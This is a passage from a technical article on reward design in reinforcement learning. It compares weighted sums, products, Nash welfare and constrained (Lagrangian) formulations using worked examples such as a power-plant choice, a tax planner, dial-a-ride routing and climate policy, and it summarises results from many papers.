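where x is each worker's number of coins. The score is thus a generalised Gini, and another coin for the richest worker is worth nothing until the planner taxes it and gives it to someone else. Michailidis and colleagues use a similar measure, named after the economist Amartya Sen, that omits the factor N/(N − 1). The four weights would then be 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. A correction that looks like a technicality decides whether the richest worker counts at all.

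Zheng and colleagues also compared their planner with the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula for optimal tax rates, and the planner scored 16% higher. The planner had an advantage in this comparison because they had set up the formula to favour people with low incomes, not to maximise the product. In a second paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tuned the formula's key parameter to each objective. The planner's lead on the product was then 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten.

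The second paper also reports results for a different objective, the sum of the workers' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of the worker's pre-tax income. Utility falls with labour and rises with wealth, but more slowly as a worker gets richer. The planner beat the formula by 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. This objective favours the poor twice, through the weights and through the shape of the utility curve, so a designer who intends only one should drop the other.

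In a simple economy where each worker made one decision, the planner's tax rates closely matched the formula's, which suggests that the training method works. In the larger simulation, the planner could account for trade between workers, which the formula leaves out. When the tax on the second-highest bracket went up, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled workers earned less even though they never paid that rate. The workers also learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax, but the planner kept its lead.

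The evidence for using such a planner outside the simulation is much weaker. In the 2020 experiments with paid human participants, it balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez formula, although it did better on a measure that weights low incomes more heavily. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for real policy and do not apply to any actual economy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), likewise calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse its learned policies for real-world use.

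### A sum and a product in an energy-sharing neighbourhood

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) compares a weighted-sum reward with a product reward in a simulation where households, offices and a school share a limited supply of electricity. Each building's agent decides how much to use, store, buy, sell or give away. The weighted sum was 0.8 times a score for avoiding over-consumption plus 0.2 times a score for the building's own comfort. The product multiplied the two scores.

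Suppose a building scores 0.9 for avoiding over-consumption and 0.1 for comfort, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.74 and the product of the two scores is 0.09. Raising comfort by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the sum but doubles the product. An agent that used no electricity and left its building with no comfort would earn 0.8 under the sum and 0 under the product.

Chaput and colleagues built the simulation to compare learning algorithms, and the two rewards have different scales, so a higher score on one doesn't make it the better rule. In the largest setting, with 100 buildings and needs that vary over the year, the best algorithm averaged 0.84 with the sum and 0.81 with the product. If both terms lie between 0 and 1, a product averaging 0.81 means that each term averaged at least 0.81, whereas a sum averaging 0.84 is possible with an average comfort of only 0.2.

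### Is a single reward enough?

The tax planner maximises a single number, but that number isn't a fixed weighted sum of the workers' coins. The limits of weighted sums therefore don't necessarily apply to other scalar rewards, and the dispute over scalar rewards is partly about this difference.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*, arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases and prefer a general solution based on one reward.

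*Scalar reward is not enough* argues the reverse, that a single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards. The paper accepts that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but argues that animals balance drives that no single signal could combine, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. It also argues that building general AI around a single reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it worked.

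Two formal objections to weighted-sum rewards are the convex-hull limit and their inability to represent strict priorities. Suppose the authority puts homes first and considers income only to break ties. A penalty of $101M per household reproduces that ranking for the plans in this example, because none earns more than $100M. But the expected penalty for a one-in-a-million chance of displacing a household is then only $101, so the agent would take that risk for $102, a trade that strict priority would reject. A larger penalty fails in the same way at a smaller probability.

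Bowling and colleagues work out which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and start from four standard axioms:

- **Completeness:** the preferences rank every pair of options.
- **Transitivity:** the rankings don't go in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
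- **Continuity:** for any middling option, some gamble between a better one and a worse one is exactly as good.

Strict priority for homes breaks continuity, because no gamble that includes a chance of displacement is as good as a lower income with no displacement. Scoring average outcomes by Nash welfare breaks independence. The taxi outcomes (3, 0) and (0, 2) both score 0, so under independence an even mixture of them should be no better than either. But the mixture's average outcome, (1.5, 1), scores 1.22.

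If preferences meet all four axioms, a suitable reward exists. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility, just as the tax planner's reward is the change in its score. However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. It requires that putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor γ, which can depend on the event but not on the histories. They prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if such a reward exists, and provide a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

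An operator who applies Nash welfare to each run meets the first four axioms but breaks the fifth. A single ride in A and a single ride in B are equally good, since both score 0. If the taxi first completes another ride in A, the totals become (2, 0) and (1, 1), which score 0 and 1. Multiplying by a discount factor cannot turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. The operator can fix this by letting the taxi observe a running count of rides, because the reward can then depend on that count.

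David Abel and others defined a goal as a ranking of policies and found rankings that no reward based only on the latest step can express. Bowling and colleagues, who discuss this earlier work, instead define goals by their results, so that the agent still has to work out how to achieve those results.

The theorem does not address one practical objection in *Scalar reward is not enough*. If the operator decides that rides in B matter more, a taxi trained only on the combined reward has no record of how many rides each action brings to each neighbourhood. If it had learned these numbers separately, it could recombine them under the new weights.

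## How behaviour changes when weights change

Designers who dislike an agent's behaviour usually change a weight and retrain the agent. In the power example, most such changes leave the agent's choice of power source the same, and a few switch it to another. With displacement at $50,000 a household and carbon at *p* dollars a tonne, the scores in millions of dollars are 100 − 0.5*p* for coal, 70 − 0.05*p* for hydro and 59 − 0.02*p* for wind.

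### Switching points

With these scores, the agent switches from coal to hydro at about $67 a tonne and from hydro to wind at about $367. Between those two points, its choice stays the same.

| Change in carbon price | Plan before | Plan after | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to $70 | Coal | Hydro | −90% |
| $100 to $200 | Hydro | Hydro | None |
| $360 to $370 | Hydro | Wind with storage | −60% |

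Someone who tested only carbon weights of $100 and $200 might conclude that the weight has no effect, while someone who tested $60 and $70 might think the agent is extremely sensitive to it.

Raising the carbon price past $67 also increases the number of displaced households from 0 to 400, although the price of displacement hasn't changed. A designer who varies only the carbon price will find different switching points depending on the price of displacement. At $100,000 a household, for example, hydro never has the highest score, and the agent switches directly from coal to wind at a carbon price of $87.50.

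Adding options doesn't necessarily make the agent's behaviour change more gradually. The agent never chooses the gas plant from the previous section, whatever the weights. Even if the authority could build any mixture of coal and hydro, the agent would still switch from all coal to all hydro at $67. The change is gradual when each further cut in emissions costs a little more than the last, as in the invented world economy earlier, where every extra $100 on the carbon price eliminated another 10 billion tonnes.

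If an agent always finds the best plan, raising only the weight on one harm can't increase that harm. Suppose the agent picks plan A when the weight on carbon emissions is low and plan B when it is higher. A scores at least as well as B at the low weight, and B scores at least as well as A at the high weight. Raising the weight must therefore have lowered A's score at least as much as B's, which means A emits at least as much as B. So when extra weight on a harm makes it worse, either something else in the reward changed too or the agent failed to find the best plan.

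### Extra weight that backfired

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts. Automated checks score each chart from 0 to 1 on syntax (16 rules, such as whether every split in the flow joins up again), readability (15 measures of complexity) and faithfulness (seven measures of similarity to a reference chart). The reward either weights the three scores equally or gives one of them 60% and the others 20% each. An invalid chart, such as one that the software can't parse, gets a reward of −1.

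The table shows how each model's score on a quality changed when the weights went from equal to favouring that quality. The scores are averages over the valid charts for 105 test descriptions.

| Quality given 60% of the weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
| Faithfulness | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |

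Extra weight raised the intended score in only one of the six cases. The most striking result is the fall in Llama's syntax score, which the weights alone can't explain. The Llama model trained with equal weights did better on all three qualities than the one trained with extra weight on syntax, and it produced more valid charts (102 against 82). Under the syntax-heavy reward, its valid charts average 0.86, compared with 0.68 for the model trained on that reward, so a better policy was available that training didn't find.

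Rombach and colleagues suggest that the uneven weights weakened the learning signal. Training compares four charts for the same description, and if those charts hardly differ in syntax, a reward based mostly on syntax gives little guidance. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns more generally that these algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign of failure.

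It's also unclear how much the weights contributed to the collapse. Rombach and colleagues ran two versions of the equal-weight reward that were mathematically identical but used separate code. Llama scored 0.926 for syntax with one and 0.869 with the other. When they skipped an earlier stage of training on example charts, the same two versions gave 0.664 and 0.839. The run that scored 0.664 closely resembles the failed syntax-heavy run, with readability of 0.885 against 0.884, so Llama could fail the same way with equal weights. Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as a default, but their results better support repeating each training run several times before attributing a result to the weights.

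Removing the penalty for invalid charts made no measurable difference to Llama, but Qwen began drawing nearly the same simple chart for every description. This raised its readability score from 0.923 to 0.964 and lowered its syntax score from 0.888 to 0.750. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty had kept Qwen's charts varied, because charts of different processes need different structures to be valid.

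### Transport and land use

In *Learning to Dial-a-Ride*, Jacobsen, Lischka and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to route electric vehicles that pick up and drop off passengers on request. They varied the weights on energy use, waiting, lateness and completed requests in a setting with eight vehicles and 100 requests.

| Weights (energy, waiting, lateness, completion) | Requests completed | Total energy (kWh) | Average wait | Average lateness |
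|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 43.4 | 58 s | 0 s |
| 1, 1, 1, 10 | 100% | 48.0 | 57 s | 0 s |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 74% | 30.4 | 64 s | 0 s |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 100% | 46.6 | 49 s | 40 s |

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the third row is equivalent to cutting the completion weight to 0.1. Increasing that weight from 0.1 to 1 raised completion from 74% to 100%, so a further increase to 10 could not improve it. Jacobsen and colleagues call the behaviour in the third row overly conservative. The agent used 30% less energy there than in the first row, but only about 5% less per completed request, so most of the saving came from leaving passengers behind.

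In the last row, lower weights on waiting and lateness led the agent to pool passengers, carrying an average of 1.82 at a time instead of one. The average wait fell even though waiting now mattered less. This doesn't contradict the rule about raising a single weight, because the lateness weight changed too. Jacobsen and colleagues liked the result and used these weights in their later experiments, though a passenger who needed to arrive on time might have preferred different ones.

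The right weights can also depend on factors outside the reward, such as the budget. In *Learning to Incentivise*, Pardo-González, Vosough and colleagues (2025) simulated paying drivers in central Helsinki to take routes that reduce congestion or emissions across the area. With an unlimited budget, an agent that minimised only travel time cut total travel time by 16%, and one that minimised only emissions cut carbon dioxide by 9%. The second agent tended to increase travel time, sometimes above its level without payments. Equal weights reduced both travel time and emissions when the budget was unlimited, but with a limited budget, travel time was slightly worse than without payments. Pardo-González and colleagues therefore suggest giving travel time more weight when the budget is limited.

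The severity of the conflict is uncertain. They write in their abstract that minimising travel time increases emissions, but report in their results section that emissions are lower at every budget than without payments.

*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (Yao, 2026) is closer to the power example because its weights are prices. An agent reassigns land in a 25-kilometre square on the lake's western shore. The reward assigns $246 a year to a hectare of crops, $238 to trees and $295 to built-up land, and adds bonuses for keeping each type of land in large blocks and for planting trees near water. With those values, the agent made a mixture of changes. Yao then raised the value of crops by 35%, to $332, to represent the benefits of regenerative farming, and conversion to crops became the main change.

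Based on land values alone, the switching point is $295. Built-up land would still be the most valuable use after a 19% increase, but crops would overtake it after a 21% increase, so an error of a few per cent in the estimate could change what the agent does with much of the shore. The study shows the direction of the effect but not where the switch occurs, because the bonuses shift the actual switching point and Yao compared only a few reward designs, describing the differences in words.

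The agent also did poorly on the term with the largest final weight, a penalty for crops and buildings beside water. A simple search that always took the best single next step removed every such violation in the tests, but the trained agent left some and achieved only about two thirds of the search's gain in total reward. Yao suggests this may be partly because the agent's observations leave out the water, so the agent probably can't tell which plots are next to it. If that's right, raising the penalty further wouldn't help much.

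### When almost any weight works

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. They trained over 500 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches a colour on a screen. The reward is a bonus for a correct press, minus a penalty for the fingertip's distance from the button and, optionally, a penalty for effort.

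Selder and colleagues found that without the effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference either. They conclude that designers don't need to find one exact set of weights.

Performance was more sensitive to the weight on the effort penalty. With three of the four effort measures tested, weights above 10 stopped the arm from completing the task, and in one case it didn't move at all.

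Whether changing the weights changes behaviour seems to depend on whether the terms conflict. Moving towards the button reduces the distance penalty and makes the bonus easier to earn, so changing the balance between those two terms rarely changes the best action. The effort term conflicts with both, because the arm uses the least effort when it stays still. Similarly, the dial-a-ride agent can always save energy by refusing a passenger, and no power plan is best for income, carbon and homes at once.

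The success rate also makes the arm look less sensitive to its weights than it is, because it can't rise above 100% and doesn't measure other changes, such as training time. Training took 12, 17 and 24 million steps with bonus weights of 8, 50 and 100, respectively. The dial-a-ride completion rate has the same limitation. Three of the four sets of weights reached 100% but produced quite different services.

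The effect of a weight also depends on how often the agent can earn the term. In another task, the arm follows a moving target, and the agent earns the bonus at every moment the fingertip is inside it. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8, which was fine for pressing buttons, made tracking worse. Selder and colleagues suspect that the repeated bonus adds up to a much larger total. They advise designers to keep such a bonus small and to leave out the effort penalty unless the arm's movements are unstable.

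None of this explains the flowchart results, where the syntax-heavy model did badly even by its own reward. The problem there was in the training, but a designer who looked only at the final behaviour could easily have blamed the weights.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers don't know at which weights an agent's behaviour will change, so they try some weights, watch what happens and adjust. Selder and colleagues say this is still the usual approach in their field, although one training run for a detailed model of the body can take 12 to 72 hours. Researchers rarely publish the rewards that failed, so other designers repeat their mistakes.

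Tuning can also produce a reward that suits only one learning algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in computational experiments that a reward which works well with one algorithm, or one set of training settings, can work badly with another. They then watched experts design rewards for a small task and found the same overfitting. The agent in this task must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas the agent maximises a total over time. Giving some reward for being hungry but not thirsty seems sensible, for example, but could lead the agent to stay beside the water and never look for food.

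The flowchart experiments suggest that a similar problem can arise between models. The same change in weights ruined Llama's syntax but barely affected Qwen's. Rombach and colleagues warn against reusing a reward from one model family on another.

This makes tuned weights hard to read as a statement of values. Suppose the power authority's planning software is bad at finding hydro plans, and an engineer keeps raising the carbon price until, at $400 a tonne, the software proposes one. That price partly reflects a fault in the software. If the authority later installs a better planner and keeps the same price, the new planner will choose the wind farm instead, because $400 is above the second switching point.

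### Checking the trade-offs a reward implies

A designer can catch some bad weights without training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published rewards for self-driving cars by working out how much risk of a crash each one would accept in return for progress. Suppose a car earns 100 for completing a 10-kilometre trip, loses 400 for a crash and earns nothing if it stays parked. If *p* is the chance of a crash on each trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

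100(1 − p) − 400p = 0

which gives p = 0.2. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one trip in five. To reject any car that crashes more than once in a million kilometres, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 10 million.

The rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed this test badly. By their estimate, even the most cautious one would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Most of the rewards they could check also gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to never setting off.

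Such small penalties may make training easier. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 10 million it might learn only to stay parked, much as the dial-a-ride agent neglected passengers when operating costs had too much weight. Lowering the penalty until the car starts driving solves this training problem, but it also reduces how much a crash counts in the reward.

The same test works on the Lake Malawi reward. Before the bonuses, the original values make it worthwhile to clear a hectare of forest for crops that add $8 a year, or for buildings that add $57. People who live by the lake could judge those trades without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. The exchange rates calculated earlier for GCAM-Gym are another use of this test.

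Another check is to have people rank some outcomes and count how often the reward agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of this kind called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It builds on a standard statistic, Kendall's tau, which without ties is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

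A coefficient of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the exact reverse. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient helped them choose rewards that led to better policies.

Suppose an official ranks wind first, hydro second and coal last. The table shows how well four pairs of prices agree with this ranking.

| Price per tonne | Price per household | Ranking by reward | Kendall's tau |
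|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | Coal, hydro, wind | −1 |
| $190 | $50,000 | Hydro, wind, coal | 0.33 |
| $90 | $100,000 | Wind, coal, hydro | 0.33 |
| $190 | $100,000 | Wind, hydro, coal | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same tau, but the agent builds the plant the official wants only in the third row. Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, whereas an agent acts only on the top-ranked outcome. A designer should also check whether the top choice is right, and include in the ranking some outcomes that a strong optimiser might find but a person would reject.

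### Training many policies and choosing afterwards

A designer can train policies for many different weights, discard the dominated ones and let the people responsible choose from the rest, instead of searching for the right weights. Those people compare consequences, such as degrees of warming and dollars of output, without having to say what either is worth in the abstract. If they change their minds, they can pick another policy without new training.

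Biswas and colleagues did this for climate policy with a model called JUSTICE. Each of the model's 12 regions has an agent that chooses, every year from 2015 to 2300, how much of the region's emissions to cut and how much of its output to invest. All the agents share the same two rewards. One is the world's economic output minus climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and the other is 1 divided by the global temperature rise. Biswas and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of weights and trained a set of agents for each, using ten random seeds. After they removed dominated policies, 22 remained.

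They highlighted three of these policies, one for the climate, one for the economy and one as a compromise. For the climate, they passed over the policy with the lowest temperature and chose one with much higher output and only slightly more warming, a trade-off they could see only after training both. The compromise policy still passes 2 °C and reaches about 3.5 °C by 2300.

They also compared the compromise with the single policy produced by RICE50+, an established model that maximises one measure of welfare. The compromise did slightly better on both average temperature and output. But RICE50+ uses a different climate model and projects much lower long-run temperatures, so this small lead may not mean much.

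Choosing afterwards also lets people consider things that the reward left out, such as the inequality in regional emissions that Biswas and colleagues measured. Emissions were more equal on average under the compromise than under either the climate policy or the economic policy. They think rich regions probably emitted more under the economic policy to support growth. In RICE50+, the Gini coefficient, calculated by counting each region once regardless of population, rose to about 0.5 by 2100.

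These comparisons can identify the fairest of the 22 policies but not the fairest possible policy, because no agent was optimising for fairness. Like any method that uses weighted sums, this one also misses compromises inside the convex hull.

The designer's other choices remain, including the formula for the climate reward. That reward is 1 divided by the temperature rise, so going from 1 °C to 1.5 °C lowers it by 0.33, while going from 3 °C to 3.5 °C lowers it by only 0.05. GCAM-Gym's squared penalty, by contrast, increases more for the same amount of warming when the world is already hot. Someone choosing among the 22 policies wouldn't see the assumption built into the climate reward, although it helped determine which policies were on the list.

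The main practical drawback is the amount of computing required. Biswas and colleagues report training for 1 million steps but do not make clear whether that is the figure for each pair of weights or the total for all 100 pairs. One run from 2015 to 2300 takes 285 steps, so each pair got either about 3,500 practice runs or about 35. They do not report how many hours training took or what hardware they used. JUSTICE can represent 57 regions, but they grouped these into 12, partly because training 57 agents would take too much computing.

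Adding a fairness reward would multiply the number of training runs needed. If the weights sum to 100% and move in steps of one percentage point, there are 101 combinations for two terms, 5,151 for three and 176,851 for four. At 12 hours each, the shortest training time that Selder and colleagues give, even 101 runs would take one workstation seven weeks. Steps of ten points reduce the four-term case to 286 combinations, but a coarse grid can miss a policy that scores highest only within a narrow range of weights.

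Most points on an even grid are also wasted. If the power authority tried 100 carbon prices from $10 to $1,000, it would get coal six times, hydro 30 times and wind 64 times. Biswas and colleagues suggest choosing new weights according to what earlier ones produced. For the power plans, this could work as follows:

1. Find the best plan at a carbon price of zero, which is coal, and at a very high price, which is wind.
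2. Work out where those two plans tie, at about $85.
3. Find the best plan at $85. It is hydro, which is new.
4. Work out where hydro ties with each of the others, at $67 and $367, and find the best plan at both prices. Neither search turns up anything new, so the list is complete.

Five searches replace 100 and also give the exact switching points. They are guaranteed to miss nothing only if each one finds the best plan. If a learning agent does the searching, a failed run at $85 could return the coal plan, and the authority would never learn that the hydro plan was worth considering.

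## Limits instead of fixed penalties, and weights that adjust themselves

Sometimes the people in charge already know what outcome they need, and trying out weights is a roundabout way to get it. If the power authority has to keep emissions to 100 kilotonnes, it could test carbon prices until the agent proposes a plan that complies, or it could give the agent that limit directly.

A fixed penalty lets an agent cause any amount of harm if it earns enough by doing so, whereas a limit caps the harm. With a penalty of $50 a tonne, an agent will emit 500 kilotonnes whenever doing so earns more than $25M extra. Under a limit of 100 kilotonnes, the agent may not emit 500 however much it would earn, but it also has no reason to cut from 100 to 60. A designer who wants both to cap emissions and to encourage cuts below the cap can set a limit and also penalize every tonne emitted within it.

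### Maximising a reward within a limit

The standard model of a learning agent's task is a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the chances of each next situation depend only on the current situation and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit *d* on the expected total of some harm *c*:

maximise E[Σ γᵏ rₖ] subject to E[Σ γᵏ cₖ] ≤ d

When there are several harms, each has its own limit. Because of discounting, a tonne emitted later counts less against the limit than a tonne emitted today, so an agent could comply by delaying its emissions. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by measuring harm as a plain average over all steps.

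Most algorithms for this problem combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = return − λ·(harm − limit)

The number λ is the multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the agent is maximising an ordinary weighted sum with λ as the penalty. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(harm − limit))

where η is the step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

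Suppose the authority's reward counts only income, with no term for displacement, and emissions are limited to 100 kilotonnes. The multiplier, in millions of dollars per kilotonne, starts at zero, and η is 0.00001. At each step the agent picks the best plan at the current multiplier.

| Step | Plan chosen | Emissions minus limit | Multiplier, in dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Coal | +400 kilotonnes | Rises by $4 a step, from $0 to $24 |
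| 7 to 10 | Hydro | −50 kilotonnes | Falls by $0.50 a step, to $22 |
| 11 | Coal | +400 kilotonnes | Jumps to $26 |
| 12 to 19 | Hydro | −50 kilotonnes | Falls by $0.50 a step, to $22 |

From then on the last two rows repeat, with one step of coal for every eight of hydro. The two plans score the same when the multiplier is about $22.22 a tonne, because coal earns $10M more and emits 450 kilotonnes more. Average emissions over a cycle are (500 + 8 × 50)/9, or exactly 100 kilotonnes, and average income is $91.1M. A smaller η would narrow the swings in the multiplier, but the ratio of coal to hydro steps would still be one to eight.

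The tie point is also the cost per tonne of tightening the limit. To average 99 kilotonnes instead of 100, the agent must replace coal with hydro slightly more often. Each replacement gives up $10M to save 450 kilotonnes, so the extra kilotonne costs $22,222, or $22.22 a tonne. In general, the multiplier matches this cost because of how the agent and the multiplier adjust. If the last tonne earned more than the penalty on it, the agent would emit more, exceed the limit and push the multiplier up, whereas if it earned less, the agent would cut back and the multiplier would fall.

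### Limits on averages and limits on every run

The authority is building only one plant, so an average of 100 kilotonnes is of little use. If an engineer stopped training at step 11, the result would be the coal plant, which always emits five times the limit, rather than the hydro plant, which always meets it.

The constrained problem defined above limits only expected harm, and Roy and colleagues point out that its best policy may need to randomise. In this example, the best policy builds coal with a probability of one in nine. Such a policy might suit an operator with hundreds of small generators and a yearly emissions budget. If the limit applies to each plant, the right answer is hydro at $90M, and lowering the limit from 100 to 99 kilotonnes adds no cost.

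Averages can also hide bad runs in less contrived settings. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. With one adjusting multiplier, the average safety cost during training was 13.7, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of at least 48 and the worst hundredth at least 83. The Sauté method adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, which is similar to tracking the running totals that non-linear rules need. At least 99% of its runs had no safety cost, and its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the multiplier method.

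A single overall limit also doesn't guarantee safety in any particular situation. Some researchers therefore let the multiplier vary with the situation. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for self-driving cars, a multiplier of zero means the situation is safe, a finite one means the car is on the boundary, and one above a set threshold means no safe option remains.

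With plain multipliers, as with a weighted sum, the agent cannot choose some compromises. Suppose the authority has ruled out hydro and sets a limit of 300 kilotonnes. The gas plant, with $75M and 280 kilotonnes, is the best single plan that complies. But at every carbon price, either coal or wind scores higher than gas, so the agent alternates between coal and wind at around $83 a tonne and never proposes gas.

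*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small mathematical problem with the same feature. With any fixed penalty, the solution either breaks the limit or cuts the harm far more than necessary, and plain multiplier updates never settle. Damping the updates recovers the right answer, and the researchers describe this as equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared violation. In the power example, coal exceeds the limit by 200 kilotonnes. At $1,000 per squared kilotonne, that adds a $40M penalty, so coal scores 60 and gas wins with 75.

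### Why multipliers swing, and how to steady them

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why multipliers tend to be unstable. For a fixed policy, the mathematically exact response sets the multiplier to zero if harm is below the limit and to its maximum if harm is above it. Changing the multiplier in small steps avoids jumps between these extremes, but the penalty then lags behind the agent's behaviour. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), on walking robots, suggests that this lag is one reason robots break limits while learning.

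Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a method from control engineering. The ordinary update responds to the accumulated excess over the limit. They added responses to the current excess and to how fast it is changing, so the penalty acts sooner and then eases off. This reduced the swings, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillation and frequent violations with such controllers. They cut violations by up to 74% with a different controller.

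Yu and colleagues' method can raise the multiplier before the agent reaches the limit. On a simulated walking robot with a cost limit of 25, the plain method finished with an average cost of 22.5, but 38.7% of its training updates were over the limit. The new method reduced that share to 6.7% with almost the same reward. Its multiplier moved more than ten times as far per update, which suggests that the plain method's slow reactions were a bigger problem than movement in the multiplier. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator, but they matter when a system learns while running real equipment.

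### Limits compared with hand-tuned penalties

Roy and colleagues at Ubisoft measured how hard it is to meet several requirements by tuning penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven weights for each penalty. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs complied and many also did well at the task. With two requirements, only two of 49 runs both complied and did well, and with all three, none of 343 did.

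They then stated the percentages as limits and let multipliers set the penalties. This worked for each requirement separately. With all five limits at once, the agent met them but didn't learn the task, because it had settled into harmless behaviour that earned no reward. They fixed this by adding another limit, that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and used that limit's multiplier to strengthen the main reward. The comparison isn't quite even, since the five-limit runs trained for 10 million steps and the penalty runs for 3 million.

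Ramirez and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They took 20 numbers spanning six orders of magnitude and used each first as a fixed penalty and then as the step size for updating a multiplier. None of the penalties came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised one that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. But a poorly chosen step size usually just slows training, whereas a poorly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved. Using a multiplier added 2% to 5% to the training time.

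The results from Yu and colleagues are more mixed. They compared methods on HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, in which the agent sees first-person images. The table shows how each method's average cost compared with the limit across the 18 settings.

| Method | Settings within the limit | Lowest cost, as share of limit | Highest cost, as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
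| Fixed penalty | 11 | 0.1% | 481% |
| Plain multiplier | 3 | 64% | 195% |
| Multiplier with Stooke's controller | 9 | 68% | 105% |
| Sauté | 7 | 55% | 849% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 18 | 6% | 93% |

The fixed penalty met the limit more often than the plain multiplier did, but its costs varied widely. In two settings it met the limit by doing almost nothing, earning a reward of 0.01 where Yu and colleagues' method earned 44 and 26. The plain multiplier usually landed just above the limit. In 14 of its 15 failures the excess was under 15%, so a designer could probably have fixed many of them by setting a slightly lower target. Sauté did much worse here than in the driving task. Yu and colleagues took the other methods' results from archived runs, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps.

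Some designers still prefer fixed penalties. Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, trained an agent to run 25 charging points at a workplace. The agent loses 50 points per kilowatt-hour discharged or wasted and 5 per kilogram of carbon dioxide. If drivers' average satisfaction falls below 80%, it also loses 50 times the shortfall. The researchers chose these weights by experiment. They acknowledge that a constrained method could handle satisfaction, but they consider penalties effective and simpler to implement.

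The simple approach worked in simulation, where the agent cut emissions by up to 87% compared with charging every car immediately. But the exchange rates are odd, since a satisfaction level of 70% in one time step reduces the reward by 5 points, as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide does. Ou and colleagues set the satisfaction and discharge weights equal to keep the two terms on the same scale, but one term counts kilowatt-hours and the other is a fraction that can't exceed 0.8. The reward also has no term for overloading the transformer, whose rated capacity is an obvious candidate for a limit. Overloads still stayed below 7 kilowatt-hours, compared with up to 1,093 under immediate charging.

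Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for requirements that nobody may trade away, and penalties for preferences with no clear threshold, such as lower emissions.

### Strict priorities

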